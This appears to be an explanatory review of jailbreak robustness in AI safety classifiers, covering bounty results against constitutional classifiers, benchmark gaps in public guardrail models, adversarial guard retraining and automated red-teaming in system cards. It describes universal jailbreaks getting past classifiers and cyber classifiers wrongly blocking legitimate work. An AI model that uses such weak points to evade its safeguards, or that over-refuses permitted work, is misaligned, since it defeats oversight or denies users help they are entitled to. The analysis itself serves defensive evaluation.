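Cunningham and colleagues ran bounties against four systems, each with eight forbidden questions. They called a finding high-risk if a single attack got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Costs in the table are relative to the first system.

| System | High-risk findings | Findings per million attack queries | Relative cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
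|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 findings against the first system were universal jailbreaks, and so was one of the two against the exchange classifier. They took an average of 27 hours to find for the first system and 100 hours for the exchange classifier. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the production version in an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming, and the one high-risk finding against it took 30 hours.

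The table gives strong evidence of lower cost but weaker evidence of greater robustness. If the production version had been no better than the first system, 198,000 queries would have produced between three and four findings on average. Even treating the first system's rate as exact, there would have been about a 12% chance of one finding or none. The queries also aren't independent, since a skilled attacker may send thousands while developing one idea. The four systems guarded different Claude models, and the team changed the questions and payments partway through.

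Red-teaming results for the two-stage system depended heavily on who attacked it. Participants in its bounty found no jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this system, using substantial effort and automated tools. They don't mention any such finding for the production version.

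A jailbreak may also make a model's answers worse. On a set of difficult science questions, one attack reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32%, and another reduced it to 49%. Such losses offer some protection, but the gap between the two results suggests that other attacks could reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the production version adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, and that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% with the original system to 0.05%. As the table shows, a later version of the original design already refused only 0.073%, so most of the fall came before the new architecture. The 87% figure also compares two different measures. The 0.38% is an increase in refusals in a sample of conversations, and the 0.05% is the share of queries flagged during a month in which the system ran on real traffic in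 shadow mode, which normally means that its decisions don't affect users.

### Why benchmark scores can mislead

Outsiders can't test Anthropic's classifiers under the same conditions, but they can download and test others. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten public guardrail models from companies including Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA and Alibaba. Developers can put these classifiers around their own systems. The 1,445 test prompts covered 21 categories. Most came from public collections, and Young wrote 145 for the study.

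Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%. It classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. One explanation is contamination, meaning that a model was trained on the test prompts and memorized the answers. This is plausible because many of the public jailbreaks date from 2022 and 2023, and a guardrail's developers have good reason to train on them.

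Contamination could have raised the public score, but Young's new prompts also differed in style. Most public prompts ask openly for something harmful, while many of the new ones use the language of business or research, so a model could fail on them without having memorised anything. Young acknowledges that unfamiliar prompts, a narrow range of training styles or a real lack of ability could each explain the gap.

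Some of the new labels are also debatable. Young presents as an attack a prompt that asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up information). A guardrail may be right to let this through. Young reports close agreement between annotators, but that shows only that they applied the same standard.

The mix of harmful and harmless prompts also affects the scores. Young's totals imply that about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones, so a guardrail that passes almost everything will score better on the public set. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but Young's figures imply that it caught about 21–22% of the harmful public prompts and 19–27% of the harmful new ones, so nearly all of its apparent drop comes from the different mix. By the same calculation, Qwen3Guard did get worse at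 catching harmful prompts, from about 90% of the public ones to roughly 29–36% of the new ones.

A tester could isolate the effect of contamination by writing new prompts that match the public ones in style, difficulty and share of harmless items. If accuracy were still much lower on the new prompts, memorisation would be the likely cause.

Young also found a failure that ordinary accuracy figures don't show. Two of the guardrails answered the prompt as if they were chat assistants, instead of classifying it, in 11–14% of their responses, and some of those answers were harmful. Young identified these cases automatically and checked only a sample by hand.

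Young found two cases in which a smaller guardrail beat a larger one from the same family, whereas Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers caught more jailbreaks. Sharma's team trained models of five sizes on the same amount of data and compared them at the same false positive rate. In Young's comparison, the smaller LlamaGuard-3 flagged about 36% of harmless prompts and the larger one about 3%, so the smaller one may have done better simply because it was stricter.

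### Retraining a guard against an adapting attacker

If a guardrail fails on unfamiliar prompts, a developer can keep generating new ones and training on them. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, did this with Qwen3Guard as the starting point. An automated attacker keeps a growing pool of ways to disguise a prompt. In each round, it tries to disguise training prompts so that the current guard misclassifies them, and it stops after a success or a fixed number of attempts. The guard then trains on both the disguised prompt $\tilde x$ and the original $x$:

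$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{CE}}(G_\theta(\tilde x),y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{CE}}(G_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

Here $G_\theta$ is the guard, $y$ is the original prompt's label, $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, and $\lambda$ was 1 in all the experiments. The attacker then chooses and improves its disguises for the next round based on what worked and what failed. Redwood, by contrast, updated its filter only once during its last round of attacks.

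The finished guard caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine public benchmarks, compared with 84.7% for the original Qwen3Guard. Training on a fixed set of attacks from the strongest version of the attacker gave 89.6%, so about half of the gain came from letting attacker and guard adapt to each other. The protection partly carried over to families of attack that the team kept out of training, where the attacker's success rate fell from 54% against an early guard to 26% against the last one. With a fixed pool of disguises, the rate fell only to 49%.

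Qi and colleagues also trained the guard on disguised harmless prompts, so that it couldn't treat a disguise as a sign of harm. The finished guard allowed 80% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A version trained without disguised harmless prompts allowed 59%, and one trained without any harmless prompts allowed 25%. Both of these versions caught more harmful prompts than the finished guard, so a developer who measured only misses would have chosen one of them.

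As in Redwood's automated attacks, the label is correct only if the disguise preserves what the prompt asks for. The benchmark results give another reason for caution about Young's comparison, since a public benchmark can evidently still be hard. In Qi's tests, the original Qwen3Guard caught 98.2% of harmful prompts on one public benchmark and 52.0% on another.

### Testing before release

Developers now automate much of this work. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes a typical setup, in which one model writes or alters attacks, a second is the target, and a third judges whether the target's answer is harmful. This gives a success rate for each kind of attack and harm. Because the judge can be wrong, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) uses a separate panel of judges to confirm that an answer is harmful.

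Published jailbreak scores don't always cover the classifiers placed around a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company ran its main jailbreak tests on the model alone, without its production classifiers. Half the prompts in the fixed test sets came from an attacking model that had supplied no training data. In another test, automated attackers adapted over several messages, and the model passed only if it withstood every attempt in a series. This is much harder than achieving a good average, because a model that resists 99% of independent attempts has only a 37% chance of withstanding 100 of them.

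OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves 8.5% for the other safeguards to stop. If a classifier missed 5% of all attacks and its errors were independent of the model's, about 0.4% of attacks would get past both. If every attack the classifier missed also got past the model, the figure would be 5%. Testers therefore have to attack the complete system as well as each layer. OpenAI says it retests its systems on all the jailbreaks from earlier rounds and runs new automated attacks. It also says that for GPT-5.6 it had added classifiers that read the model's activations.

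Anthropic's system card for *Claude Fable 5* describes a different response to a flagged request. When the classifiers detect cybersecurity work, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, which Anthropic cites as a sign that the classifiers work. This result shows that they detect ordinary cyber tasks, but not that they detect disguised requests, which capability tests don't normally include. The card covers deliberate attacks on the safeguards separately.

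Strict cyber classifiers also interfere with legitimate work. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that the trigger rate of safety classifiers on one benchmark fell from 42% to 5% with that model, while its measured robustness to attack changed little. According to the security company NeuralTrust, Opus 5's cyber safeguards use a probe followed by a classifier, the arrangement Cunningham and colleagues tested on weapons questions.

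Government institutes also test some of these systems. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of an update from OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute sent the company more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Its testers had seen unpublished design details, and some of the reports led to improvements in the classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues thank the same institute, its US counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI for red-teaming versions of Anthropic's system, but don't say what each found.

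The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the broadest outside assessment. For some kinds of malicious request, the institute's experts compared two models released six months apart and needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other. The comparison covers only those two models, and the institute says safeguards vary in strength between models. It has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.
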